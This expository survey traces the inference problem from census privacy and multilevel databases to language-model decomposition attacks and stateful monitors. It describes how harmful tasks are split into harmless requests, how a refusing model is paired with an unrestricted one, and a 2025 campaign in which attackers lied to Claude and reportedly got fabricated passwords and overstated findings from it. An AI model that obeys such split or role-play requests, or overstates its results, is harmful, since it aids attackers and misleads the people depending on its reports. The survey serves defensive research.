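An office can therefore set a limit on total loss in advance, usually called a privacy budget, and divide it among everything it plans to publish. For a count, a common method adds random noise with an average size of 1/*ε*. With a budget of 1 split evenly, the office could publish two counts that are typically off by 2 people each, or ten that are typically off by 10. More refined calculations show that the total loss from many small releases can grow more slowly than the sum of their individual losses, if the office accepts a tiny probability of a larger loss.

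The budget covers all releases, whoever receives them, so users can't exceed it by pooling their answers. Per-user counts and histories had failed to stop this kind of collusion. But all users share the same budget, and once it runs out, the office has to stop answering new questions or accept a larger privacy loss.

The guarantee protects one person's contribution, so it is weaker for secrets that several people share. If the privacy loss is limited to 0.5 per person, the limit for a household of five is 2.5. The guarantee also doesn't prevent people from applying general findings to individuals. In Lipton and Wong's example, the car someone drives is a good predictor of their salary. A differentially private study could establish that link, and a reader could then estimate the salary of a driver who was never in the database.

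More importantly for the owners of multilevel databases, differential privacy is meant to hide whether any one person is in the data while publishing facts about the whole group accurately. It would do little to help an intelligence agency conceal its size. With a privacy loss of 0.1, a count of 20,000 staff would typically be off by about 10.

The definition also sets no limit on the total loss. An office has to decide how much accuracy to give up, and the US Census Bureau had to decide this for a whole country.

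### The US census as a practical test

US law forbids the Census Bureau from publishing data that identifies a person. For the 2010 census, the Bureau swapped some households' records with those of similar households elsewhere and then published billions of figures, many of them for individual blocks. Blocks are the smallest areas in the census, and many have only a few dozen residents.

Each figure about a block's residents narrows down who could live there. *What is Aggregate?* gives a made-up example of a block with three male residents whose median age is 30 and whose mean age is 34. Given only the number of male residents, there are 317,750 possible combinations of ages. The median reduces these to 2,883. Adding the mean leaves 31, because once the median and the total are fixed, the youngest resident's age determines the oldest's.

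A team led by John Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, tried this on the real 2010 tables. A computer searched for records that fit the published figures and produced one for each of the 308.7 million people in the census, giving their block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. When the team compared these with the confidential records, 46 per cent matched exactly. Allowing an error of one year in age raised this to 71 per cent.

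The reconstructed records had no names, so the team linked them to commercial data that did. This gave possible names for 138 million people, and the team confirmed 52 million of these matches, or 17 per cent of the population. An outside attacker could not have checked which matches were correct, and most would have been wrong. When the team repeated the test with more accurate names and ages from the census itself, it confirmed 179 million matches.

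Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper of the University of Minnesota argued in 2021 that most of the matches in the reconstruction could be due to chance. They simulated blocks and found that a randomly chosen age and sex would match someone on the same block about 53 per cent of the time. If they also assigned everyone the most common race and ethnicity on their block, about 41 per cent would match on all four, not far below the Bureau's 46 per cent. They compared the Bureau's experiment to a clinical trial without a control group.

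Abowd and colleagues replied with a more detailed analysis in 2023. They reported that, with some ages grouped into ranges, an attacker could use the published tables alone to verify that every record was correct in 70 per cent of blocks, which held 97 million people. Within those blocks, they looked at 3.4 million people who were easy to single out and whose race or ethnicity was not the most common one on their block. An attacker could infer these people's race and ethnicity with 95 per cent accuracy, whereas guessing the most common answer would have been wrong for all of them.

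Ruggles and Van Riper seem right that the 46 per cent figure proved little without a comparison. But chance does not explain the later result, though that result concerns only about 1 per cent of the population. Whether the result justified adding noise to the census is partly a judgement about how harmful it is to reveal someone's race or ethnicity.

For the 2020 census, the Bureau adopted a method based on differential privacy. It added noise to counts for areas from the nation down to the block, then adjusted them so that none was negative and the counts for smaller areas added up to those for larger ones. It kept each state's total population and each block's number of housing units exact.

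Christopher Kenny and colleagues at Harvard tested a trial version from April 2021 and found that the method tended to undercount people in voting precincts with a mixture of races or parties. The Bureau then made the data used to draw electoral districts more accurate by raising the privacy loss from 12.2 to 19.61. In the worst case across all the tables in the release, a loss of 19.61 allows one person's data to make some result more than 300 million times as likely. The method still protected people against reconstruction in the Bureau's own tests, but the formal guarantee is so weak at a loss this high that confidence in the method has to come largely from those tests.

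Much of the remaining error was in the data for the smallest areas. When the Bureau released the data in August 2021, it warned that some blocks might appear to have residents but no occupied homes, or children living without adults. It advised people to combine blocks into larger areas, where the errors tend to cancel out.

Alabama had sued to stop the method before the release, but in June 2021 a federal court declined to block it. In September 2025, Republican groups in Florida asked another federal court to bar the method from the 2030 census, arguing that the law requires an actual count of the population. In 2020, the Census Bureau had added no noise to the state totals that determine how many House seats each state gets.

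## What did the database researchers conclude?

Researchers studying multilevel databases never found an equivalent of differential privacy, which limits leaks no matter what the person reading the data already knows. By the mid-1990s they recognised that no program could find every inference, but they disagreed about how useful a program that found only some of them would be.

### Partial tools and assurance, 1989–1994

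*Inference-security analysis using resolution theorem-proving* (1989) was an early attempt at a partial tool. An analyst lists the facts and rules that an adversary is likely to know, and a program derives everything that follows from them using resolution, a standard method of automated proof. The program can also handle facts that are true only at certain times, or only probably true. The researchers hoped for "the first truly practical tool" for analysing indirect inferences, simple enough for experts with no computer training, although those experts would still have to write the list of facts and rules.

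In *On Some Research Issues in Multilevel Database Security* (1992), Ravi Sandhu called inference control clearly important but did not include it among the four issues he chose for the coming decade. Those were combining integrity with confidentiality, object-oriented databases, distributed databases, and evaluating systems in parts.

Two papers from the June 1994 workshop in Maine show how much the researchers disagreed. LouAnna Notargiacomo published both in *Research Directions in Database Security VI* (1995). In one, Thomas Garvey reported on DISSECT, SRI's tool for finding inference channels in a database's design. He claimed it would detect every path formed of meaningful relationships, and no other paths.

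Garvey compared this with Binns's search, which treated two columns as related if they had the same name. That search could connect unrelated columns. It could also miss the link between a column of home telephone numbers and a column of office numbers, which a user can match despite their different names. In DISSECT, the designer could declare that both columns held telephone numbers. But if the designer declared nothing, DISSECT assumed that the columns had no values in common. Garvey's claim therefore seems to hold only for relationships that someone had already described to the tool.

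In the other paper, Donald Marks of the Department of Defense wrote that no technique developed so far gave reliable assurance against inference. Programs that searched the design of the tables found only general rules, such as that a job determines a grade. Tools that collected more rules from experts could find subtler inferences, but could not determine when the list was complete.

Marks was particularly worried about knowledge discovery, now usually called data mining, in which a program searches records for patterns that nobody has specified. An attacker could leave such a program running for days. Marks proposed that defenders use the same programs. Defenders could compare LOW data directly with HIGH data, whereas an attacker has only the LOW data and must search it without knowing what the secret looks like. But the defenders' search would also turn up many coincidences, and someone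 would have to check each one.

In October 1994 Lunt published a three-page paper with the hopeful title "The Inference Problem: A Practical Solution". It followed a longer paper by Marks in the proceedings of that year's National Computer Security Conference. The solution could be practical without being complete, and Lunt's group had not expected DISSECT to find every channel.

The case for partial tools depends on what they are compared with. Marks compared them with a guarantee, and they fell well short. Garvey started from a designer trying to label a database by hand, which he thought extremely difficult to do well. A tool that finds ten inference paths the designer forgot is useful even if it misses an eleventh, as long as nobody treats a clean result as proof that the database is safe.

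### The three answers of 1996

The 1996 report by Ashby and colleagues is the closest the field has to an official conclusion. Ashby and Jajodia wrote the first version at MITRE. Gary Smith, who had set the 1989 workshop's homework problem, wrote the final version with two colleagues at Arca Systems. The report gives a different answer for each part of the problem.

The researchers considered data association solved because designers could already store a sensitive link in its own HIGH table. This prevents direct disclosure of the link, but doesn't stop a user from inferring it some other way.

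For cardinal aggregation, they wrote that effective mechanisms "remain a topic for research", which is a weaker claim than saying the problem can't be solved. But they did not count the per-user accounts of Motro and colleagues as a solution, and if Meadows was right that the policies themselves were unsound, no mechanism could have solved the problem.

Ashby and colleagues wrote that a complete solution to inference in general is not possible, because nobody can account for outside knowledge and human reasoning. They cited a research agenda that Binns had published earlier in the 1990s. Thuraisingham's proof of unsolvability applies even if someone has written down every rule, whereas Ashby and colleagues doubted that anyone could.

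Human reasoning is a separate problem, even when everyone has the same facts. Ashby and colleagues list several ways people reach conclusions, including strict deduction, generalising from examples, analogy, rules of thumb and statistics. Someone who remembers how another company staffed a secret project might recognise the same mix of specialists at Acme, and nobody could predict that from rules about Acme's tables. Ashby and colleagues observe that artificial intelligence researchers had the opposite goal of making computers infer as much as possible.

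The researchers advised limiting the problem and solving parts of it. Denning limited it with a closed-world assumption, and Binns planned to treat one class of inference at a time. A solution can be complete within such limits, but an adversary doesn't have to stay within them.

### Why evaluators did not test for inference

The 1985 criteria for trusted systems had no direct requirement on inference or aggregation, and neither did the interpretations that the US government added for networks in 1987 and for databases in 1991.

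The National Computer Security Center left inference and aggregation out of the 1991 database volume because no specific technique had yet gained broad acceptance. It commissioned the report by Ashby and colleagues as one of five companion volumes on subjects still too unsettled to include there. The report describes mechanisms that vendors could add to their products, but it warns readers not to treat anything in it as criteria.

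Ashby and colleagues thought that inference didn't belong in a product evaluation at all, because evaluators grade a product before it holds any customer's data. Unlike timing, this reason for leaving out a requirement would still apply once the techniques improved.

They therefore gave the task to the developer of each system, the agency acquiring it, and the authorities that certify and accredit it. Certification is a technical check of a particular system, and accreditation is an official's decision to accept the remaining risks and let it operate. These people also need to repeat the check, because an authorised user can mistakenly enter data that creates a new inference channel.

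This gave the work to the people with the relevant knowledge, but every agency had to do it separately, perhaps with staff new to the problem. The criteria could arguably have helped with part of it. An evaluator can test whether a database that claims to enforce a limit of 300 telephone book entries counts them correctly, though not whether that limit is safe. Without a requirement to count correctly, a vendor presumably got no credit towards its grade for building a reliable counter.

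### Deciding how much risk to accept

According to Ashby and colleagues, an organisation's classification rules should prevent direct disclosure but need only reduce inference to an acceptable level. This is a significant concession, because the research they surveyed dealt only with classified information, which people can go to prison for disclosing directly.

An organisation decides what is acceptable through a risk analysis. It identifies the information it must protect, the weaknesses that could expose it, and the people who might exploit them. It then estimates how likely they are to do so and chooses its controls. For inference, the main threat is an insider who is allowed to see some of the data but not all of it. The drawbacks of a control include its price and any loss of speed, function or ease of use.

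The secret is which critical technologies Acme uses, and the weakness is that employees' degrees suggest what they are. The threat might be a clerk who sells information to a competitor.

| Control | Effect on the clerk | Cost to Acme |
|---|---|---|
| Label every education record HIGH | The clerk can't read any of them | Staff without a HIGH clearance can't look up degrees |
| Label only the specialists' records HIGH | The clerk may notice which records are missing | Fewer staff lose access |
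| Leave the records open and review the query log | The clerk may be deterred, or caught too late | Someone has to read the log |

A risk analysis lets Acme compare these options openly. But to choose between them, Acme has to estimate how likely the clerk is to work out the technology from a given set of records. Researchers had no reliable way to calculate that likelihood, so the result would depend heavily on the analyst's judgement.

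Ashby and colleagues list four needs that the organisation has to balance. It must protect its information, give employees what they need to do their jobs, operate at a reasonable cost, and deal efficiently with outside organisations. These needs often conflict. To save money, for example, an organisation may want to give employees the lowest clearances possible, but the more data it labels HIGH, the more employees need a HIGH clearance.

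The best choice also depends on what is in the database. Ashby and colleagues accept that even storing everything at the highest level may be reasonable if only a small part of the data would otherwise have a lower label.

### What reached products

By 1994 Oracle, Informix and Sybase had begun to sell multilevel databases. In a paper for that year's workshop, Sandhu pointed out that these products labeled whole rows, while most of the research had assumed a separate label for each value. Designers therefore had to translate their requirements into a simpler labeling scheme than the one researchers had studied.

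The standard solution to data association puts the sensitive link in its own table, so labels on rows are enough. But the solution was awkward to use. When a clerk adds a new employee, the name goes into a LOW table and the link to a salary goes into a HIGH one. A database would normally treat both changes as one transaction, so that either both take effect or neither does.

According to Notargiacomo and Kenneth Smith of MITRE, the new products could run a transaction that wrote at several security levels only by giving it special privileges to bypass some or all of the mandatory label checks. The clerk could instead add the new employee and then the salary in separate transactions, but if the second one failed, the employee would have no salary on record.

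The products had no comparable way to handle cardinal aggregation. Ashby and colleagues report that developers of prototype systems had dealt with it by writing special controls for each application. They also state that no multilevel database then available could solve the inference problem. DISSECT and AERIE's Merlin were prototypes for designers to use before a database went into service.

Multilevel databases were also slow to find customers. Judith Froscher and Oliver Costich of the Naval Research Laboratory spent a year trying to interest vendors and military users in their design, and described the experience at the 1994 workshop. Vendors wanted to see demand before investing, while users wanted to see working systems before committing. Users also worried that a multilevel system would cut them off from improvements in ordinary software, and some would not accept one without a complete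 solution to their security problems.

Froscher and Costich promoted a design that kept each security level on separate computers and copied LOW data upwards for HIGH users. This strongly protects HIGH data from leaking to LOW users, but it does nothing to prevent inference, because LOW users can still combine whatever LOW facts they have.

### Later reviews and claims

Later work did not overcome the obstacle of outside knowledge, and some researchers stopped trying to. *Inference Detection in Database Systems*, from UC Davis, describes a program that checks users' queries and the answers they receive for five types of inference. One type depends on rules that hold for only some records, which a search of the table design would miss. For example, job title may determine salary for junior jobs, even though two vice-presidents may earn different salaries.

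The group aimed to make inference harder, not to detect every instance of it. It wanted attackers to have to ask more questions, so that a separate program that looks for unusual behaviour might notice them.

Csilla Farkas and Sushil Jajodia surveyed the field again in 2002 and described inference as a problem that database designers often overlooked.

Xue Ying Chen made a more ambitious claim in the thesis *The inference problem in multilevel secure databases*, which was to provide the first integrated solution. One of its two methods distributes access keys so that users can't complete an inference, but it works only after someone has identified all the inference channels. The other uses measures of uncertainty to find and remove channels. This second method could improve on earlier tools, but it can't account for knowledge that nobody has recorded, so it does not seem to overturn the 1996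 conclusion.

The problem also arises when data is stored in the cloud. *Secure data outsourcing in presence of the inference problem* reviews ways to protect data that an organisation stores on outside companies' servers, including servers that do not communicate with each other. Keeping names on one server and salaries on another would resemble the old solution to data association, and would work only as long as nobody combined the two.

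Ross Anderson gave a harsher verdict in his textbook *Security Engineering* (third edition, 2020). His chapter on *Inference Control* deals mainly with statistical data. He complains there that people who build modern privacy systems often don't know the early research and repeat mistakes from the 1960s. He describes a "yawning gap" between what removing names and similar techniques can achieve and what researchers, marketers and politicians would like to believe.

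Anderson also considers systems that keep a history of each user's queries, and says they have two drawbacks that are usually insurmountable. Checking a new query takes more work as the history grows, often exponentially more, and collusion between users is very hard to rule out. He adds that even if every user is honest now, an attacker may later take over one of them.

Anderson is more positive about narrow applications. In the mid-1990s a company called Source Informatics collected prescription records so that drug companies could see how well their sales staff were doing. It wanted to avoid identifying patients or revealing what individual doctors prescribed. Anderson evaluated the system for the British Medical Association, so he is not a neutral source.

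The first version replaced doctors' names with letters. Anderson and his colleagues realised that a sales representative who knew a doctor had gone skiing one week in January could work out which letter stood for that doctor by looking for a fall in prescriptions that week. The company then replaced the numbers with percentages, left out some doctors at random, and moved the figures forwards or backwards by a few weeks.

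Anderson considers the revised system a good example of a robust solution. The database was fairly simple, and its users kept asking the same few kinds of question. But by 2015 a competing system offered similar data with different protections, and people realised that a drug company with access to both could occasionally work out what a particular doctor was prescribing.

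## What is known about harmful tasks split into harmless requests?

Researchers have shown that language models usually answer the pieces of a harmful task when someone requests them separately. They have much less evidence on whether the combined answers are correct, or whether those answers help people who could have found the same information elsewhere.

### Why one request is not enough to judge

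*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the harmless example of someone who splits a robotics project into questions about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. Suppose a robotics competition bans help from language models, and a developer agrees to enforce the ban. The model can refuse to design a competition robot, but it will still answer cyclists' questions about batteries and students' homework questions about torque. A contestant who asks the same questions in separate conversations will get the same answers.

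If a contestant and a cyclist send the same text, a stateless safeguard has to refuse both, answer both, or refuse each with the same probability. Refusing at random doesn't help much. If the contestant needs five answers and the safeguard refuses 13 per cent of such requests, the contestant gets all five about half the time, while 13 per cent of cyclists and students get nothing. If the contestant tries each question twice, the chance of getting all five rises to about 92 per cent.

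In practice the texts are rarely identical, and a better classifier could catch some pieces from clues in a contestant's wording. But Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, argue that it can't remove the ambiguity, because ordinary users want the same help.

Only some harmful tasks are vulnerable to being split into harmless requests. Sun and colleagues count a task as vulnerable only if it meets three conditions: the service refuses a direct request for it, the attacker's own model can't complete it without the service, and it splits into requests that a stateless safeguard should allow.

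A decomposition attack can work even on a model that nobody could jailbreak, because it doesn't need any answer that the developer has forbidden. A reviewer could read every answer and find nothing to forbid. A jailbreak tricks the model into giving a forbidden answer, so a reviewer who reads that answer can see that the safeguard failed, and the developer can train the model to resist the trick.

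### Undecidability and mosaic prompts

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) made an early formal argument that filters can't solve this problem. They distinguish filtering by form, such as blocking a list of words, from filtering by meaning, such as blocking instructions for a crime. Their argument against filtering by meaning starts from Henry Rice's 1953 theorem. If some programs have a certain property in what they do and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has that property. Language models write programs, so no filter can always tell whether a program written by a model is malicious.

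Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. In principle, someone could run a program on such a computer until it stopped or returned to an earlier state. But a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, so checking every case is still infeasible.

More importantly, the theorem concerns the worst case, as does Thuraisingham's proof about inference channels. It allows for a filter that errs once in a million requests, and virus scanners are useful despite the same theorem. A filter can also refuse any program it can't verify, though users would lose many harmless programs. The theorem also has little to do with splitting, since it applies to a single request for a single program.

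Glukhov and colleagues give another argument, which does cover texts of limited length. Any harmless-looking text could be a forbidden text in a code that the user knows how to read. A filter that has to block every text some user could decode into a forbidden one must therefore block everything or allow everything. The argument assumes the model can apply the code accurately, and it covers only filters on the model's output. The attack it describes is also closer to a jailbreak than to a decomposition attack, because the disguised answer contains the forbidden material.

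Splitting comes in with what they call "mosaic prompts". They write a forbidden text *w* as

*w* = *S*(*e*₁, *e*₂, …, *eₙ*),

where the *e*'s are permitted pieces and *S* is the structure that joins them. The filter may see each piece, but it doesn't see *S*, which can exist only in the user's head. This argument doesn't need Rice's theorem, and it applies to filters by form as well as by meaning.

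The argument that a user can assemble a harmful text from harmless pieces proves less than it seems to, because the user must already know the text and which pieces to ask for. Glukhov and colleagues give the example of a model that supplies single letters. Any text can be assembled from letters, but someone who knows which letters to put in which order already has the text. The practical danger depends on how much of the difficulty lies in producing the pieces rather than in joining them. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers would have to assess this case by case.

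They recommend treating this as a computer security problem and adapting methods such as access controls and user monitoring. Database researchers had already tried both, with limited success.

### A safe model and an unrestricted one

The person joining the pieces can also get help from a second model. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) studies attackers who have a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker one that mostly doesn't. Many harmful tasks combine difficult but harmless work, which the capable model can do, with easy but harmful work, which the weaker model can do.

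In the main test, the attacker wants a working program with a deliberate security flaw. OpenAI's GPT-4 judged whether the program in each of 300 cases worked and contained the flaw. The capable model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, never succeeded by itself because it refused.

| Weaker model | Success rate alone | Success rate with Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3% | 43% |
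| Mistral 7B | 24% | 50% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25% | 31% |

Each figure for a weaker model alone comes from the better of two attempts, one at the whole task and one in which that model did all the parts. Splitting the task without a second model therefore achieved little.

The rise from 3 to 43 per cent is the largest of the gains. Mistral 7B could already do a quarter of the tasks without help, and Mixtral's gain is small enough that it may be partly due to chance. In another test, with 130 requests for hacking scripts, the best of the weaker models succeeded 11 per cent of the time alone and 22 per cent with help.

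Jones and colleagues used GPT-4 to grade the outputs because hiring experts to grade 12,000 of them would have been too expensive, and some of the researchers struggled to check the programs without a model's help. They hand-graded one set of tests, in which the task was to produce explicit images. For scenes in unrealistic settings, the success rate rose from 2 per cent for the best single model to 30 per cent for the pair. This result makes it less likely that GPT-4's errors explain the overall pattern.

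They did not try hard to jailbreak the capable models, and they accept that a good jailbreak might have worked better on some tasks. They argued that combining models would still work if jailbreaking became impossible. The developer of the capable model does not control the weaker one.

The models in these tests are now old, and the result mixes claims that later work lets us examine separately. A model may answer the pieces, but the combined answer may still be wrong. Even a correct answer may be no better than what the attacker could have found in a library or got from an unrestricted model.

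### Do models answer the pieces?

In August 2026, Liao and colleagues published a much larger test. They took 600 harmful goals, 50 in each of 12 fields including fraud, privacy, chemistry and cybersecurity. An unrestricted model turned each goal into five neutral-looking questions. Eight other models answered each question in a separate session, giving 24,000 answers. Another model then judged whether each answer was a refusal.

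| Model | Refused outright | Refused in part | Did not refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 11.1% | 5.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.8% | 19.2% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.4% | 8.7% | 85.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.2% | 4.1% | 94.7% |
| All eight models | 3.2% | 7.2% | 89.7% |

The models answered about nine in ten pieces. If refusals were independent, about 58 per cent of goals would get five full answers, or about 31 per cent for GPT-5.2. Refusals probably cluster on the more obviously harmful goals, which would make the true figures higher.

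GPT-5.2 often declined to help with a harmful purpose but then gave general information that was still useful for it. Liao and colleagues regard this as a critical failure, though much of that information would be just as useful to someone with a legitimate purpose.

The refusal rate also doesn't measure how useful the answers were. The judge counted vague or incomplete replies as answers, and the smallest model, Qwen3 0.6B, had the lowest refusal rate. The test had no comparison group of similar questions from ordinary users, so it can't show whether the models refused in response to hidden harm or out of general caution.

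### Do more capable models give more help?

Liao and colleagues then had the unrestricted model combine each set of five answers into a response to the original goal. Because the same model combined every set, differences between the responses should come mainly from the answers. Four language models judged the responses in pairs, without knowing which models had supplied the answers. Each chose the response that would give more practical help towards the goal, and a result counted if at least three agreed.

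Within the Qwen and Gemma families, the judges generally preferred responses built from larger models' answers. Comparisons between families were less clear. DeepSeek-Chat did worse than its general ability would suggest, probably because it refused more questions outright, which left less to combine. Families also differ in training data and safety training, and models within one family may differ in more than size.

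The judges often disagreed. When they compared Qwen3 32B with GPT-5.2, at least three of the four agreed on a winner for 81 per cent of the goals, but all four agreed for only 20.5 per cent. Liao and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.07 for this comparison, on a scale where 0 means judges agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 means they always agree. The highest value for any pair of models was about 0.43. With so little agreement, a majority verdict is weak evidence about which of two strong models is more dangerous, though the difference between a very small model and a large one is easier to believe.

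The study also includes a mathematical argument that better models carry more of this risk. Let *R* be the probability that a model's combined answers amount to something forbidden. Let *R** be the same probability for an ideal model whose answers exactly follow the patterns in the training data. If the attacker asks *k* questions, and Δ measures how far the real model's answers to each question are from the ideal model's, then

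|*R* − *R**| ≤ √(*k*Δ/2).

As a model improves, Δ falls and *R* must approach *R**, which may be high if the training data contains the ingredients of a harmful answer.

The bound is probably too loose to be of much use for real models. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the bound is uninformative once *k*Δ reaches 2. With five questions, this happens when Δ is 0.4 for a whole answer. A model that was off by an average of just 0.01 on each of 60 word fragments would exceed that. The bound also applies in both directions, so a poor model could have a higher risk than a good one. Liao and colleagues say that it does not show that risk must rise with model size.

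They also trained small models on separate facts taken from 100 how-to articles, leaving out the instructions the facts came from. Larger models gave the missing instructions a higher probability. This supports the idea that models can reconstruct information from scattered evidence, but the largest model was tiny by current standards, and they did not test whether it could write the instructions.

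### Is the combined answer correct?

Judges that compare two responses can pick the better one even if neither would work. Liao and colleagues therefore also had four models score each response separately, from 0 to 1, for how convincing and specific it was. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.98, but Qwen3 0.6B, small enough to run on a phone, averaged 0.85. Every judge gave the top score to more than two thirds of the responses.

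It seems unlikely that such a small model supplied nearly as much working knowledge as GPT-5.2 in 12 fields. More likely, the judges were rewarding text that looked like a good answer. Liao and colleagues did not have human experts check the responses, and they say the scores cannot support claims about real harm without expert review.

*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models grade this kind of material in chemical weapons tasks, where one wrong detail can make a whole procedure useless. A common way to grade such answers is to count their technical keywords. When the researchers had a model plant realistic mistakes in good answers, the keyword score detected only 10.5 per cent of them.

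They also applied the keyword score to published procedures for harmless chemicals, which experts had checked. The procedures contained about 40 per cent of the expected keywords, roughly the same as answers from a much weaker model, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers contained 82 per cent. Text that resembled a strong model's writing therefore scored higher than procedures known to work.

Kaunismaa and colleagues developed an alternative to the keyword score in which a model compares an answer, part by part, with reference answers. It caught 50.9 per cent of the planted mistakes. On 120 pairs of answers, its choice of the better answer matched that of human experts 88 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the keyword score and 72 per cent for choosing the longer answer.

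This is an improvement, but the better method still missed about half the mistakes. The experts also judged how well a procedure would probably work only by reading it, since nobody could responsibly carry it out.

Correctness is easier to establish for software. Sun and colleagues built 91 tasks that a program can test automatically. They distinguish between obtaining every piece and combining the pieces into a result that passes the tests. An attacker could obtain every piece and still fail because one answer was wrong or the pieces didn't fit together. These results may not apply to chemistry or fraud, where an attacker can't run a quick test and try again.

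### Does it help more than other sources would?

This claim needs a comparison with what the same person could do without the safeguarded model. Jones and colleagues made that comparison by testing the weaker models alone. Liao and colleagues did not measure how much their method adds over asking a model directly, so the judges' scores don't show how much an attacker gains by splitting a task.

Kaunismaa and colleagues studied a related method. They used a safeguarded model's answers about harmless chemistry to train an open model, one that anyone can download and modify, rather than combining answers to particular questions. Once trained, the open model can be used without the safeguarded model, whose developer then has no further requests to monitor.

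They measured how much of the gap between a weak and a strong model this training closed. If *W* is the open model's score before training, *F* its score afterwards, and *S* the score of the strong model with its safeguards bypassed, the share of the gap recovered is

(*F* − *W*) / (*S* − *W*).

The study found that training closed roughly 40 per cent of the gap in scores between the open model, Llama 3.3 70B, and the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet on eight chemical weapons tasks. The gain was larger when the safeguarded model was more capable.

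The 40 per cent figure measures how far training closed the gap with the strong model, not the share of tasks the trained model completed or how close an attacker came to a weapon. If the strong model's own instructions wouldn't work, closing part of that gap might make no practical difference. Training on openly harmful answers worked better than training on harmless ones, so refusing harmful requests still limited what the attacker gained.

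The open models on the "weak" side of the comparison also keep improving. As they do, attackers need less help with the tasks in these studies, but they may be able to use help from stronger models on harder ones. A safeguard could therefore become less important for some tasks and more important for others.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-documented real case comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In September 2025 the company detected a group it believes to be Chinese state-sponsored using its programming tool Claude Code to try to break into the computers of about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group succeeded in a handful of cases.

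The attackers' software divided the operation into technical tasks that, according to Anthropic, each looked legitimate in isolation. Claude carried them out without being shown their wider purpose, while the software tracked progress and collected the results.

But the attackers also lied to Claude, claiming that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that it was helping with defensive testing. The full report calls this role-play "the key" to getting Claude to take part, and Anthropic's shorter account describes the whole approach as a jailbreak. The attackers therefore combined decomposition with deception, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much each contributed.

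The deception probably mattered because many of the tasks were not as clearly harmless as a question about motor torque. Testing stolen passwords or copying a database is acceptable only with the owner's permission. A security firm might ask for the same work, but Claude would need some reason to believe the owner had agreed.

In this case, the attackers got into real systems, which is evidence that some of the results were correct. But Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work. The attackers had to check its results, which they could do by trying the passwords.

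Anthropic points mainly to speed and scale as evidence that Claude helped the attackers more than other tools would have. It estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. At its peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first published this as thousands per second and corrected it the next day. Most of the attackers' software was standard and freely available, so Claude's apparent advantage was that it saved labour, not that it supplied secret knowledge. This is plausible, but it is the developer's own estimate, and there was no comparison group of attackers working without Claude.

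### Later cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports that the operating model of the 2025 campaign has spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state agencies to individuals. Some of the software for running such attacks is now publicly available.

In one case, a Russian-speaking group targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them connected with Ukraine. It used automated workflows to prepare fraudulent emails, steal data and rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it. The case resembles the 2025 campaign in how much of the work the group automated. But Anthropic's account doesn't attribute Claude's cooperation to tasks that looked harmless separately, so the case is weak evidence about decomposition.

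Anthropic also analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the most dangerous users now stand out for how well they orchestrate the work rather than for their technical skill. Orchestration requires dividing a task into parts, but people also do that for ordinary projects, and an attacker may do it for efficiency rather than concealment.

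The 2026 report defines uplift as how much more harm someone causes with AI than without it, and considers speed, scale and depth. This is the right comparison, but investigators can observe only what happened with AI and have to estimate what would have happened without it. Anthropic also says it chose the cases because they were notable or new, not because they were typical.

The company noticed the activity in all of these cases. The 2025 attackers made thousands of requests, and Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. Someone who asked five ordinary questions and combined the answers at home would leave much less for investigators to find.

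## Can a monitor that remembers earlier requests stop a split task?

A stateful monitor evaluates each request together with earlier ones, so it may detect that someone has collected most of the pieces of a harmful task. This works best when the service can link requests from the same person. If one person can open several accounts that the service can't link, even an ideal monitor may be unable to stop attacks without refusing many ordinary users.

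### When the service knows who is asking

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested monitors in this easier setting. They first needed harmful questions worth splitting. Weak models could already do the tasks in some existing collections, and strong models hardly ever refused the questions in others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9 per cent of the questions in one leading collection, so an attacker would have had no reason to split them.

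The researchers had GPT-4.1 write 4,800 harder and more harmful versions of existing multiple-choice questions. They kept the 4,042 whose answers several capable models agreed on, then narrowed these to the 1,227 that Claude refused, and finally to those that two weaker models usually got wrong. This left 50 biology questions and some on cybersecurity. The researchers relied on agreement between models instead of an expert's check, so some of the official answers could be wrong.

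When asked directly, GPT-5 got only 1.3 per cent of the biology questions right, because it refused nearly all of them. Decomposition raised this to 45.3 per cent, or 50.6 per cent with an improved version, while the best of four jailbreaks reached 18.7 per cent. On models that refused less, jailbreaks often worked about as well as decomposition or better. These figures overstate the attacker's real gain, because refusals count as wrong answers and an attacker who guessed would sometimes be right.

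The monitors had to distinguish pieces of refused questions from pieces of similar questions that models normally answer. The score below is the probability that a monitor rates a random harmful case as more suspicious than a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect monitor scores 1.

| Monitor | What it judges | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B, as released | One request | 0.60 |
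| Llama Guard 3 8B, trained on examples of the attack | One request | 0.76 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, trained on examples of the attack | A user's most suspicious requests | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B | One request | 0.71 |
| Llama 3 70B | A user's most suspicious requests | 0.86 |

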